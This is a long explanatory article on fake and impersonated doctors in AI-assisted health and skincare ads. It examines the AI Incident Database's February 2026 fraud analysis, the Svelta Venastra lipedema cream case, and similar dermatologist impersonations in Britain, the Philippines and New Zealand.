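# Deepfake doctors selling skin creams in the AI Incident Database's February 2026 fraud analysis

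## What the February 2026 analysis says about fake doctors

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they never said or did. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, the researcher Siwei Lyu (2025) wrote that AI-generated faces, voices and whole-body performances had improved in 2025 by more than many experts expected.

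Sellers use these techniques to fake medical endorsements, among other things. Some endorsements feature an impersonated doctor, a real doctor whose name, face or voice the seller uses without consent. Others feature an invented doctor, and the figure on the screen is either AI-generated or footage of somebody else. An impersonated doctor can find the ad and warn patients about it, but there is nobody to do this when the doctor is invented.

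In February 2026, a blog post on the website of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms involving AI, drew a burst of press attention to fake doctors. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, wrote the post.

### How an entry comes about

According to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*, the archive opened to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs it on the model of accident records in aviation and road transport. The database's *About* page lists Atherton and Sean McGregor, the executive director, as the two incident editors. The page's leaderboard of contributors credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, followed by all anonymous submitters together with 156. The collection therefore largely reflects what one person found and had time to process.

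*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors add incidents to the database. The current version dates from 1 October 2026, eight months after the blog post, but the editors write that it keeps the earlier guide's core distinctions. Someone submits a source, usually a news article, and an editor checks whether an existing entry covers the same event. If none does, the editor opens a new numbered entry, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, picks a date, and records who built the AI system, who used it and whom it harmed. One adequate source is enough, but it has to describe a specific event with harm or near harm that would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI.

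The editors record what the guide calls "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm". They do not investigate each event afresh, so the titles often use "reportedly", "allegedly" and "purported". A "purported deepfake" is a video that a source described as a deepfake, whether or not anyone analysed the file. Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's result may not be enough on its own to justify stating as fact that AI made something.

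They also want to reserve the label "deepfake technology" for deceptive depictions of real people, and "voice cloning technology" for cases where the source establishes that a particular voice was imitated. Under a strict reading of that rule, an invented doctor would not count as a deepfake, but the label has been used more loosely in practice. Atherton's title for Incident 1359 includes "Deepfake Influencers", although the underlying article, Media Matters' *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (2025), is about salespeople who seem never to have existed, one of whom claimed to be a doctor.

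The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1341* is a typical finished entry. It describes a cream that an American patient bought after seeing an ad with her own doctor's face. Its only source is a news report from the website of the American television programme *Today*, and Atherton is its only editor. The entry lists the AI system's maker as "Deepfake technology developers" and its user as "Scammers". These are placeholders, since the entry identifies neither the software nor the people behind the ad.

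The risk category below this was assigned by a machine from a taxonomy developed at MIT. For the cream it is "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", with the cause marked as human and the intent as deliberate. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of a similar system, which uses language models to sort the database's entries. The team compared eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. For the broad area of risk, most models matched the humans' agreed answer about as often as the two humans had matched each other. For the finer subcategories, some models fell short by about one incident, which means very little in a sample of ten. The humans had more trouble agreeing on how serious the harm was, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody is likely to dispute that a fake endorsement for a useless cream belongs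 under fraud, but a machine-made severity score for it would deserve much less confidence.

### The argument of 2 February 2026

Every few months Atherton surveys the newest entries in the AI Incident Database. The *AI Incident Roundup* of 2 February 2026 covers 108 entries, Incidents 1254 to 1361, which the database added between the beginning of November 2025 and the end of January 2026. An incident may have happened long before it was added, as with one entry about an Indian election campaign in 2020.

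The opening section, "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", starts with the largest thread in the batch, impersonation for profit. Atherton describes a pattern that keeps recurring: a politician, presenter, celebrity or business leader appears to endorse a product or an investment platform, the video reaches a large audience on social networks, and the people who respond end up transferring money. Atherton's examples come from Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece, Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus, along with five entries involving Elon Musk.

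Atherton says a fake needs to be "plausible enough, for long enough" to take a viewer from noticing the video to acting on it. If he is right, it hardly matters to the seller that an expert could expose the video or that the buyer sees through it a week later, because the payment has already gone through. He adds that such videos cost little to make, that fraudsters can adjust them according to what draws clicks and messages, and that they suit the big platforms' automated ad targeting. Fraudsters can then repeat the impersonation at will. Atherton describes the main threat pattern as "industrialized plausibility" rather than superintelligence.

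The point about repetition is well supported. Atherton cites 19 of the 108 entries by number in this passage, and the full list at the end of the post contains more that would fit, such as a Turkish couple's loss of 1.5 million lira to an investment video. The point about plausibility is a sensible argument rather than a finding. People who scroll past a clumsy fake do not make the news, so the entries lean towards viewers who were convinced and cannot be used to estimate how often a fake of a given quality works.

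"Business model" is the part of the claim with the least evidence. The list at the end of the post gives how much victims lost in several cases, but the post has no figures for what the videos or ads cost, and so none for profit. For the link with ad targeting, Atherton cites one entry, Incident 1268, on fraud revenue and Meta's advertising systems. He infers a business because the same scheme keeps turning up, which is reasonable up to a point, but nobody in the post has seen the industry's accounts.

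The analysis covers health in one short paragraph. "Health-adjacent deception also shows up a lot," Atherton writes, citing Incidents 1314, 1341 and 1359 as examples of doctor endorsements and wellness marketing. He calls Incident 1317 a hybrid scam that combines medical claims with the steps that lead a viewer to pay. A fifth health entry, Incident 1338, appears only as a title in the full list.

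The table compares the five cases. For the investment case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1314* (2025) lists no platform, but News4JAX's *A grandmother says a ‘doctor’ made her believe she could increase her* (2025) reports that the victim came across the video on Facebook. The diabetes row draws on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1317*, which lists "Social media platforms" among the systems involved but doesn't name one.

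| Entry | Person shown | Product | Platform | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1314 | A doctor trusted in the autism community | An investment | Facebook | About $200,000 |
| 1317 | Elon Musk | A "17-hour" diabetes cure | Social media, none specified | No figure |
| 1338 | Nobody named in the list | Health and investment products in Montenegro and Bosnia and Herzegovina | None named in the list | No figure in the list |
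| 1341 | The buyer's own doctor, and celebrities | A cream for lipedema | Facebook | About $300 |
| 1359 | Invented influencers, one of them a supposed doctor | Batana oil for hair growth, supplements | TikTok | No figure |

The cases grouped under this heading are quite different. The doctor in Incident 1314 was not selling anything medical, but that case accounts for nearly all of the roughly $200,300 in reported losses. About $300 was spent on a health product. Musk is not a doctor, and the supposed doctor on TikTok was selling hair oil.

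The four entries that Atherton cites in the text each rest on one report, and their listed dates do not always show when the incident happened. The AI Incident Database dates the TikTok case to 4 March 2025, when the first article about it was published, so the case was almost a year old when it appeared in a survey of new entries. For the investment case, the editor's note gives 1 October 2025 as the approximate date the victim saw the video, but the date field shows 2 December, the day a fundraising page for her went up.

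### From one cream to "skin creams"

On 6 February 2026, *The Guardian* published a report by Aisha Down on industrial-scale deepfake fraud that drew on Atherton's analysis. The report's examples included "deepfake doctors promoting skin creams". Atherton's post doesn't use that phrase, and the word "cream" appears in it only once, in the title of Incident 1341 in the list at the bottom. The phrase therefore most likely comes from that entry, and through it from one patient's purchase.

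Both plurals are therefore misleading, and "skin" is slightly misleading too. The patient applied the cream to her skin to treat lipedema, a chronic condition, found mostly in women, in which painful fat builds up abnormally, usually in the legs. Readers who came to the story through the newspaper would have pictured a cosmetics scam involving several fake dermatologists. Such ads exist, but they are not what Atherton collected that winter.

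Other outlets repeated the story. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026), published on 9 February, also mentioned deepfake doctors. Its headline called the blog post a study, which suggests a sample and a way of counting. Atherton was describing the newest entries in an archive and the themes he saw in them, and he neither had nor claimed to have a sample or a way of counting.

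### Why the entries cannot be counted as cases

Atherton did publish counts in his two later surveys. His *AI Incident Roundup* of 5 May 2026 covers 109 new entries and lists 22 of them, about 20 percent, under synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud. The 11 August 2026 roundup covers 148 and lists 27, about 18 percent, under scams, impersonation and fraud infrastructure. Fraud was the largest category both times, though in August it had only two more entries than political influence operations.

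These entries don't show whether fake medical endorsements are becoming more common, or even how common they are. In the spring Atherton had been running concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. Nine of the fraud category's 22 entries come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several of those nine concern videos from 2023 and 2024. Of the ten entries he singles out as health scams, eight come from these countries, including one about another cream, a supposed "miracle" product in Albania. The apparent doubling of fake medical endorsements between the February and May lists mainly reflects a change in where he searched.

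Atherton gives the plainest warning in the August survey, about another cluster of incidents, this one in Kosovo. Reports of manipulated media around an election there had led him to work backwards through the local press. Such concentrations, he writes, "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred". In the October 2026 guide, he and McGregor extend the point to the whole archive. Coverage depends on language, press freedom, what institutions disclose and how much time the editors have, and English-language reporting is probably overrepresented. They tell researchers not to present incident counts as rates without knowing how many people were exposed, and not to assume that a country with no entries has had no incidents. None of these surveys has an exposure figure for fake doctor ads, which would require knowing how many ran and how many people saw them.

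Some uncertainty would remain even if the searching were uniform. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which Atherton co-wrote, calls uncertainty in incident reporting unavoidable, including uncertainty about the cause and extent of the harm. Each incident also adds one to the total, whatever its size. Incident 1256, in the same February batch, covers about 5,000 Swedish investors and 500 million kronor, while Incident 1341 covers one woman and a $300 cream.

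## The lipedema cream sold with a patient's own doctor

The woman in Incident 1341 is Beth Holland, an American with lipedema who bought a cream called Svelta Venastra. Most of the public record comes from two accounts. The first is an investigation by Vicky Nguyen, a consumer correspondent for the television programme TODAY, published in writing as *Woman Speaks Out After Being Scammed by Ad With Deepfake of Her Doctor* (2025). The second is written testimony that Holland's doctor, the surgeon David Amron, submitted to a US Senate committee on 29 July 2026, almost six months after Atherton's analysis. The accounts differ on whether the doctor in the ad was a deepfake.

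Amron founded the Roxbury Institute, a Los Angeles clinic that he directs, and the Lipedema Society, which he chairs. He has treated lipedema for more than thirty years, largely by surgery, so he has a professional stake in what patients believe about treatment. The medical literature mostly supports his view of the cream but gives less support to a statistic that his clinic and TODAY both used.

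### A painful disease without a cure

Two Mayo Clinic doctors, Allen and Hines, first described lipedema in the 1940s. Kruppa, Crescenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Lipedema World Alliance Delphi Consensus-Based Position Paper*, tried to establish what specialists now agree on. In a Delphi study, a panel votes on draft statements over several rounds and keeps those that reach a set level of agreement, here 70 percent. Seventy-one people from 19 countries, including 17 surgeons and 12 patient representatives, voted in the last round, and 59 statements passed. The people selling Svelta Venastra also used the face of one of the paper's twelve authors, Karen Herbst, an endocrinologist who heads research at Amron's clinic.

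The abnormal fat collects under the skin equally on both sides of the body, often in the arms as well as the legs, but usually doesn't affect the hands and feet. The affected areas hurt under pressure and bruise easily. No scan, blood test or genetic test can confirm the condition, so doctors diagnose it by taking a history, examining the patient and ruling out other causes. Many mistake it for ordinary obesity. Losing weight can ease symptoms in patients who are also obese, but most of the lipedema fat remains. Holland told TODAY that her lipedema had become very bad and painful, and that she couldn't lose weight.

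Treatment starts with compression garments, exercise (often in water) and advice on nutrition. Some patients also have decongestive therapy, which combines compression and exercise with skin care and massage meant to move fluid out of the limbs. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rare adipose disorders*, describe this conservative care as lifelong. It can reduce pain and swelling, but it doesn't remove the diseased fat. They call liposuction the only treatment shown to do that. They cite a meta-analysis of 906 patients in which complication rates ranged from 0 to 4 percent, depending on the technique. In follow-up research they also cite, relief lasted more than a decade, but it was usually incomplete and most patients had to continue conservative treatment.

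All five of those authors work in plastic surgery, and the evidence for surgery is weaker than their summary might suggest. Kruppa and colleagues also recommend considering it, but they note that the encouraging results come from studies that compared patients before and after the operation, without a control group. Randomised trials are lacking, and those under way have not produced a definitive answer. A patient could reasonably want something cheaper and gentler than an operation, which the cream's sellers appeared to offer.

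Amron told TODAY, "There's no cream that's going to treat lipedema. It really is impossible." In the Delphi study, 93 percent of the panel agreed that there is no evidence that any drug works against lipedema, and the study describes the evidence for supplements as limited. Huang and colleagues report that no drug has approval for the condition or an established effect on its course. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that treatment with a cream is impossible, but the cream would have to get through the skin in sufficient quantity and then shrink a deep layer of fat that often persists even after weight-loss surgery. Skin care is one component of decongestive therapy, so an ordinary moisturiser may have a place in a patient's routine, but it won't treat the fat as the ad led buyers to expect.

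### Are there 17 million patients?

TODAY introduced Holland as one of 17 million women in the United States "diagnosed with lipedema". The Roxbury Institute, in a press release on 5 December 2025, PR Newswire's *TODAY Show Exposes AI Medical Scams Targeting Lipedema Patients* (2025), gave 17 million as an estimate of the number of American women living with the condition, rather than the number diagnosed.

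The version about diagnoses can hardly be right. According to the review *Lipedema: Progress, Challenges, and the Road Ahead*, the World Health Organization recognises lipedema as a distinct disease in the newest edition of its classification, but the United States still uses the previous edition and has no clear timetable for changing over, so nobody can simply count American diagnoses under the new code. Doctors also miss the condition so often that 17 million diagnoses are unlikely.

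Seventeen million is a very high estimate of how many women in the United States have lipedema, diagnosed or not. Kruppa and colleagues call the prevalence among adult women unknown and give estimates from less than 1 percent to 12 percent. The United States has roughly 135 million adult women, so that range is from under 1.4 million to about 16 million, and the clinic's number is slightly above it. It looks as if someone applied the widely circulated figure of 11 percent to all of the approximately 157 million women and girls in the country around 2010.

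The 11 percent figure is poorly supported. *Lipedema: Progress, Challenges, and the Road Ahead* traces estimates of 6 to 11 percent to indirect data from patients whose lipedema had been mistaken for lymphedema, a swelling caused by poor drainage of lymph. In *Micromassage Compression Leggings Associated with Physical Exercise*, a pilot study of conservative treatment, the American figure of 11 percent refers to girls, not women. Huang and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a measure of prevalence in the population. They cite a workplace screening study of 62 people in which prevalence ranged from 4.8 to 39 percent, depending on the diagnostic threshold. An online survey of 253 women who had chosen to take part gave 12.3 percent.

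Some published figures are even higher. *Lipedema: Clinical Features, Diagnosis, and Management* puts the prevalence at around 11 percent, then gives 15 to 18 percent for the United States and Europe, and argues that these are probably underestimates because doctors miss so many cases. The leggings study gives 15 to 19 percent for patients at vascular clinics, who are much more likely than other women to have leg problems. The higher figures may well come from such clinics. Doctors do miss cases, but that doesn't show how many they miss, and Huang and colleagues suspect that volunteer samples push the estimates up. In his Senate testimony, Amron wrote of "millions of women worldwide", which is much easier to defend.

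### What the ad promised

Holland found the ad on Facebook. According to the press release, the fraudulent video lasted 30 minutes. It is unclear whether all of it played on Facebook or some of it ran on one of the websites the sellers sent people to.

The ad promised "deep, long-term transformation" and claimed that over 11,532 women had tested the cream, with 96 percent reporting noticeable improvements. That is more than 12 times the 906 patients in the liposuction meta-analysis cited by Huang and colleagues, which pooled several earlier studies. TODAY tried to find the company behind the cream but couldn't reach anyone.

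Even if the 11,532 women existed, the result would be weak evidence that the cream works. Kruppa and colleagues note that symptoms stay stable in some patients and fluctuate in others, so some women would feel better after a month with any cream, or with none. People who have paid for a remedy also tend to hope it is working. Researchers deal with both problems by giving a comparison group a dummy cream and assessing everyone's pain and limb size the same way. The ad's claim, as quoted by TODAY, includes no comparison group or measurements, only women saying they noticed something. Moneywise's *This woman fell for a deepfake of her doctor, and lost $300* then made the claim sound stronger by describing it as a promise of 96 percent effectiveness.

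The sellers also borrowed from real lipedema care. They said the cream would relieve pain and help drain retained fluid. Patients who have had decongestive therapy would recognise drainage as one of its aims, and someone who had read about the disease for years might have found the claim more convincing than someone who knew nothing about it. But according to Kruppa and colleagues, there is no evidence that even drainage massage by a trained therapist treats lipedema when used alone.

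The ad also featured supposed testimonials from Oprah Winfrey, Kelly Clarkson and Carnie Wilson. According to the press release, the video displayed the logos of CBS, FOX and CNN to suggest that these broadcasters had covered the product. Winfrey told TODAY that she "does not sell any product" and that a security team works every day to get false ads taken down. Nguyen also found ads for drinkable versions of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs and for diabetic care creams, some of them with a fake certificate from the US Food and Drug Administration. Earlier in 2025, TODAY's weatherman, Al Roker, had received a link to a video in which he appeared to recommend a remedy for high blood pressure, a condition he doesn't have.

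### Real footage of one doctor, a fake of another

TODAY reported that the sellers had taken footage of Amron and the celebrities from the web and "digitally manipulated" it. Two days after the database's date for the incident, the clinic said in a press release that the video combined pirated clips from Amron's YouTube channel with AI-generated footage of Herbst and AI-generated likenesses of the three celebrities. Amron likewise wrote in his testimony that the scammers used "actual footage" from his channel and added a "fully AI-generated likeness and voice" of Herbst.

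If he is right, Holland saw real footage of her doctor. The sellers took clips of a lipedema surgeon, presumably talking about lipedema, and put them into an ad for a cream he had never endorsed. Anyone with ordinary editing software could have done that part long before generative AI. The headline "Ad With Deepfake of Her Doctor" would then be inaccurate, because the ad did contain deepfakes but her doctor was not one of them.

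The clips may still have been altered in a way that Amron did not think worth mentioning, for instance with new sound, and TODAY's phrase "digitally manipulated" would cover that as well as simple cutting. Neither TODAY nor the clinic published an analysis of the file. The press release and the testimony come from the same clinic, so neither independently confirms the other. But Amron is well placed to recognise his own videos, and he had little reason to play down the use of AI. Elsewhere in the testimony he calls the scheme a "coordinated deepfake" and blames AI for exploiting his patients' trust. Moneywise reported that fraudsters had copied his "image and voice", although neither TODAY's article nor Amron's testimony mentions a fake of his voice.

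The distinction affects how far AI explains Holland's purchase. She told TODAY that the cream seemed so promising because she thought it "was affiliated with Dr. Amron". By Amron's account, that impression came at least partly from genuine footage. The synthetic Herbst may have delivered the recommendation while the clips of Amron made it credible, in which case the sales pitch would have needed both. Holland might also have bought the cream after seeing a cruder video made without AI. The database's test of whether the AI made a difference is therefore harder to apply here than the entry's title suggests.

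Herbst's role in the video is unclear. According to the press release, the video's supposed source was a fake "Dr. Suzanne". The wording most naturally means that the AI-generated figure had Herbst's face and voice but used Suzanne's name, though it could also mean that Suzanne and Herbst were separate characters. Amron's testimony doesn't mention a Suzanne.

The video seems to have imitated the face and voice of a real endocrinologist, Herbst, without her consent, but used a name that belonged to nobody at the clinic. The false name would have made the fake harder to expose, because a cautious patient who looked up Dr. Suzanne would have had no real clinic to ring, and Herbst could have searched for her own name every day without coming across the video. One of Herbst's patients, though, might have recognised a doctor she trusted and assumed the name was a mistake.

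It is more useful to trace where each ad got its name, face, voice and footage than to sort the cases into impersonated and invented doctors, because they don't divide neatly. In Amron's case, the person and the footage were real, and only the context was false. A tool that looks for signs of AI generation could therefore pass those clips as genuine.

### Six bottles and a refund

Holland ordered six bottles for $300. The cream arrived but didn't help her lipedema at all. She reported the payment to her credit card company as fraud and got a refund.

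Retellings rarely mention the refund. Moneywise reports in its headline that Holland lost $300 and advises readers to dispute such charges with their card company, but doesn't mention that she did so successfully. *AI Deepfake Medical Scams Exposed on TODAY Show* (Todoros, 2025), a post for the security company BrandShield, also describes a victim who lost $300 and calls the treatment non-existent. Nothing in the bottles treated lipedema, but the sellers did send a product. This may have helped them, since a buyer who has received something has a less obvious complaint than one who has received nothing.

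TODAY reported neither a laboratory test of the cream nor any injury to Holland from using it. Amron worried that buyers of such products "don't know what's in them". He also feared that patients would put off proper care for a disease that can get worse. All the voters in the Delphi study agreed that missed or delayed treatment makes patients worse off. There is no record of whether Holland delayed any treatment because of the cream. She was already a lipedema surgeon's patient when she bought it, so her situation differs from that of someone who has never had a diagnosis.

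TODAY did not report who ultimately paid for her refund. Banks usually try to recover disputed payments from the merchant, so the sellers may have lost the money from this sale. Yoav Keren, BrandShield's chief executive, warned on the programme that not every victim of a medical scam gets the money back.

Svelta Venastra had more buyers than the one in the database. Amron told the Senate that some of the people who contacted his office had already paid for the cream, "including several of my own patients". He didn't say how many had paid or how much they spent in total, and nobody outside the business knows how many people bought it.

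### Eleven days of reporting ads

The clinic first heard of the video from patients in the summer of 2025, and by early September the reports had increased significantly. Patients called or wrote after seeing what looked like Amron endorsing a miracle cream, and many forwarded the video.

According to Amron, his team warned on its social media accounts that neither he nor Herbst had anything to do with the product, and explained how to recognise and report such fakes. The clinic's web developer, who also handles its digital marketing, looked into Svelta Venastra and concluded that it was not a legitimate medical business. He reported every version of the ad he could find, along with the accounts that had published them, to Meta, Facebook's owner. He also contacted the sellers' domain registrars and the search engines that were sending people to their sites.

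Versions of the ad came down after the reports, but each time another soon appeared, and this went on for eleven days. Atherton argued in the February analysis that fraudsters can repeat an impersonation at will, and Amron described what that is like for the target. The sellers could upload the same material again from another account, while the clinic had to find and report each copy separately. Amron didn't say how many versions there were or how long any of them stayed up, so his account can't show whether Meta responded slowly or responded quickly but the sellers were faster.

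A private clinic with its own web developer is also unusually well equipped to do this reporting. A doctor in a small practice would probably have had to do it between appointments and might have given up sooner.

With no other options left, the clinic approached several television networks, hoping publicity would help where the reporting systems had not. TODAY took up the story. Its reporters tried to trace the companies behind the lipedema cream and the other medical products they had found, but got no comment from any of them. Speaking about the trade in general, Keren said that many such products can be traced only to shell companies in East Asia, and that a scam aimed at Americans can be run from Europe on servers in South America. Nothing TODAY published connects Svelta Venastra to a particular country or person, so the sellers who profited from the cream remain unidentified. Keren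 also put the profits from medical scams at billions of dollars, but TODAY's article gives no basis for the figure, and drug makers pay his company to fight such scams.

Meta told TODAY that the lipedema ad featuring Winfrey was no longer on Facebook, and that it uses facial recognition to remove deepfakes of celebrities. The article gives no figures from Meta on how many people had seen the ad, how many versions had run or how much the sellers had paid for them. Those figures would show the scale of the scheme much better than anything the clinic or its patients could provide. Meta's statement about one ad also offers only modest assurance to the clinic, which had already seen ads disappear and return.

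After the broadcast, Amron testified that the fraudulent video "was eventually removed" but that versions of the scam had since resurfaced. He gave no dates and named no platforms.

Amron was the first witness listed for *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on fraud against older people, and he asked Congress in general terms for stronger protection against AI impersonation. IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Rick Scott, said Americans over 60 lost $7.7 billion to scams of all kinds in 2025. Amron argued that older patients are especially vulnerable because they trust their doctors so much. That may be true, but the lipedema case is weak evidence for it. TODAY didn't give Holland's age, and according to Huang and colleagues the disease typically emerges at puberty, pregnancy or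 menopause, so many of the women such an ad might reach are well under 60.

There seems to have been no public news of the case since the hearing. As of early December 2026, no arrest, lawsuit or seller's name has been reported.

### The database entry a year later

TODAY's article is still the only report under Incident 1341 in the AI Incident Database, which gives 3 December 2025 as the incident date. The story became news that day, and Todoros wrote about the broadcast the same day. But Amron's patients had been contacting him since the summer, at least three months earlier, so a monthly plot of medical deepfakes based on the database would show this one too late.

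The entry lists five people as harmed: Holland, Amron, Winfrey, Clarkson and Wilson. It omits Herbst, although she is the only doctor whose face and voice the sellers are known to have synthesised. TODAY's article doesn't mention her, so an editor working from it alone couldn't have known to include her. The article does report Holland's refund, but the entry's short description says only that she lost money and spent about $300. A reader who stops there will assume that she never got it back.

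The entry's description of the audio is more careful. It lists "synthetic audio generation technology" without specifying voice cloning, which is sensible because the only source doesn't establish whose voice the sellers imitated. Amron's testimony would now justify the more specific label, though for Herbst's voice and not for his. The basic facts about Herbst had been available for much longer, in a press release from the clinic that included her name and the AI-generated footage. It had been public for almost two months when Atherton published the February analysis.

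## Dermatologists used to sell other skin products

In three cases from 2025 and early 2026 that are not in Atherton's analysis, sellers of more ordinary skin and beauty products also used dermatologists without their consent. The British sellers used a dermatologist's name, the Philippine sellers imitated a dermatologist's voice, and the New Zealand ad presented a dermatologist's face as someone else's. There is good evidence of AI use only in the Philippine case.

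### Bee venom cream under a borrowed name

In March 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? searched Facebook and Instagram for suspicious health and beauty ads and picked out 12 sponsored ones. Three were for a bee venom cream, and the rest were for weight-loss patches, diabetes devices, prostate drops and a breathing device. Which? called the exercise a snapshot, and 12 hand-picked ads can't show how common such ads are.

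According to Which?'s *Social media platforms are failing to block dubious health ads*, the sellers claimed that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British medicines regulator, had developed the cream, and that the British Association of Dermatologists and the charity Allergy UK recommended it. All three denied any connection. A medicines regulator doesn't develop creams, but a shopper might notice only the familiar initials.

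Two of the three ads came from Facebook accounts posing as Emma Craythorne, a dermatologist with more than 150,000 Instagram followers who has appeared on a television programme about skin conditions. Facebook shows the account's name above each ad, so the recommendation would have seemed to come from her. The sellers claimed the cream would remove wrinkles completely in a week, break down abnormal tissue to cure skin tags, and cure hidradenitis suppurativa, a chronic disease that causes painful lumps and abscesses. Craythorne called these claims "nonsense". Which? adds that some small studies have found bee venom helpful for wrinkles, eczema and acne, but that the benefits were nothing close to what the sellers promised.

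The article's subheading mentions "deepfake doctors", but Which? doesn't describe an AI-made face, voice or video in any of the 12 ads. According to its findings, somebody opened accounts in Craythorne's name and bought advertising. The prostate drops came with a fake news article about the neurosurgeon Ben Carson, and the account selling the breathing device used a stock photograph of a doctor. The sellers may have used AI for some of the text or pictures, but nobody has shown that they did.

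On the review site Trustpilot, some buyers of the cream complained that it never came, and others that they would have to pay to send it back to China. One reviewer reported a very bad reaction that needed steroids. The review is anonymous, and Which? gives neither medical confirmation nor a list of ingredients. Caithness Business' *Scam Adverts for Medical Products* (2025), a Trading Standards notice dated 27 June, refers to "some customers" who had to seek medical treatment, rather than one reviewer. The notice links to the Which? article as the original article, so it probably isn't independent evidence of more injuries.

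Craythorne had also heard from a man who wanted to buy his diabetic wife a blood glucose monitor that an account in Craythorne's name had promoted. She said she and her team had sent Meta "countless emails" without being taken seriously. By the time Which? contacted Meta, the ads it asked about were gone, which Meta credited to automatic detection. The profiles that had posted them were still live, so whoever ran them could presumably have posted new ads. Meta removed the profiles only after Which? passed them on.

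### Cloned voices for a whitening lotion

The Philippine case comes closest to a deepfake doctor promoting a skin cream. In January 2025, several Facebook ads showed the dermatologist Vicki Belo and the newsreader Mel Tiangco apparently recommending Hally Whitening Lotion. VERA Files' *AI voice clones of Mel Tiangco, Vicki Belo used in FAKE lotion* (2025) examines a 5 January ad made to look like a report by the broadcaster GMA News. Tiangco seems to announce that the country's top dermatologist has shocked the beauty industry with a replacement for moisturisers, whitening creams and serums. Belo then appears in an inset and seems to say that her research has given millions of Filipinas ageless skin at a very low price.

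VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, noticed that the sound didn't match either woman's lips and that after a few seconds the first voice stopped sounding like Tiangco's. It also found the original recordings. Tiangco had been presenting a news item about the pre-Christmas rush of passengers. Belo's footage came from a video she posted on Instagram in July 2024, in which she talked about treatments to replenish collagen and never mentioned the lotion.

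The original videos show that the sellers replaced the sound. They probably used voice cloning, because other ads for the lotion paired the same footage of Belo with different speeches, which is much easier with software than with a hired mimic. But a mimic could have read the script, and VERA Files neither identifies any software nor reports a result from a detection tool. The sellers don't seem to have altered the lips at all.

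They had also used a suitable clip, whether by choice or by luck. Belo was talking about collagen in the real video, and in the fake speech she says the lotion contains collagen, so her setting and manner would have fitted the pitch. Amron's real footage probably helped the lipedema ad in the same way.

The lotion is not on the Philippine Food and Drug Administration's list of cosmetics with a certificate of product notification, which a company needs before it can sell a cosmetic there. Belo's own company doesn't list it among its products either. The sellers therefore had no authorisation or endorsement, but VERA Files doesn't report a laboratory test that would show what was in the bottle. The ads sent buyers to four websites with the same layout and content. CIMPLE (2024), an online collection of claims, has a record from the previous November of another supposed GMA News report, which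 credited Belo with a "Hally" serum for acne and stretch marks. The sellers, or somebody using the same brand name, had apparently been using Belo's name for at least two months.

A fake endorsement is easier to believe when the doctor also endorses real products. VERA Files' *Doc Alvin Francisco NOT endorsing Healthmates Glow capsule* (2026) describes skincare capsules sold through Facebook pages that impersonate Alvin Francisco, a radiologist who makes popular medical videos. Francisco does endorse a product called Healthmate Glow, and the sellers of the imitation added an "s" to its name. A follower who checked whether he recommended such capsules could easily have found his endorsement of the real product.

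Francisco told VERA Files that many followers had reported skin problems after using the imitation. He has an interest in buyers choosing the product he endorses, but several users' complaints are still more than the single review in the bee venom case. The evidence that AI was used is weak. A detection tool rated one graphic with his photograph as 99.9 percent likely to be AI-made, but VERA Files reports no such result for the videos, which show a celebrity interviewing him. His followers had reported several of the pages to Meta, but in April 2026 the posts were still up and new accounts were posting too.

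### An American dermatologist in Wellington

A brand called Recuvia used an Instagram video to advertise a soft-bristled face-sculpting brush, priced at $55.57 on its website. The video opens with a woman typing at a desk, while a voice with a New Zealand accent introduces the speaker as a dermatologist based in Wellington. She blames "lymphatic buildup" for double chins and puffy faces that exercise won't get rid of, and recommends the brush as a remedy.

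Gosavi (2026) reported in *Fake Wellington beauty ad steals US doctor's identity* that the woman at the desk is Abigail Waldman, a dermatologist in the United States with 436,000 Instagram followers. The clip seems to come from a video Waldman posted on 14 December, though the ad's version lacks the block of text that covered the middle of the original picture. Waldman didn't know about the ad until Gosavi's newspaper, the New Zealand Herald, told her. She said other companies had done the same to her before.

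Recuvia's dermatologist is therefore an invented doctor with a real doctor's face. Waldman's reputation can't have persuaded viewers, since the ad moved her to another country and, in Gosavi's account, didn't name the speaker. The makers needed somebody who looked like a doctor at work. They presumably chose Wellington to make her seem local and trustworthy, but that also made the claim easy to check. Ashleigh Hobbs, nurse manager at the NZ Dermatology and Skin Cancer Centre, knew that the city has only a couple of female dermatologists and that this woman wasn't one of them. She also follows Waldman and recognised her. A friend of hers, who didn't know the city's dermatologists or follow Waldman, had believed the ad.

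Hobbs concluded from the voice that "it's AI", and Gosavi quotes an AI expert on the spread of deepfakes, but neither reports a test of the recording. A New Zealander could have read the lines and ordinary editing could account for the text on the picture, or AI could have done both. Recuvia didn't reply to the newspaper. It described itself as a small New Zealand business, but no company of that name is on the national register. Gosavi found no buyer who had lost money or come to harm, and Hobbs thought the ad "pretty innocent" as long as the product was only a brush.

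A case from the summer of 2026 shows how AI could have hidden Waldman better. Nicole James, a British doctor in Chicago who is specialising in dermatology, posts skin and hair advice for Black patients. She told the reporter Lauren Wilkin that an Instagram account had copied dozens of her videos, made her face look about 20 years older and changed her accent to an American one. Each video repeated her advice word for word, then added a line recommending a hair oil. James didn't recognise herself until she noticed that the room behind the speaker was her own.

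Wilkin treats the use of AI as an allegation, and the evidence is James's own side-by-side comparison of the videos. The matching words and room make the copying hard to doubt, and it would be difficult to age a moving face and change an accent across dozens of videos without AI. The account had more than 20,000 followers, and one video had reached a million views. When James warned her followers, she found they had already seen the altered version. She said she and many of them reported the account, but nothing happened.

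### What AI adds to an old fraud

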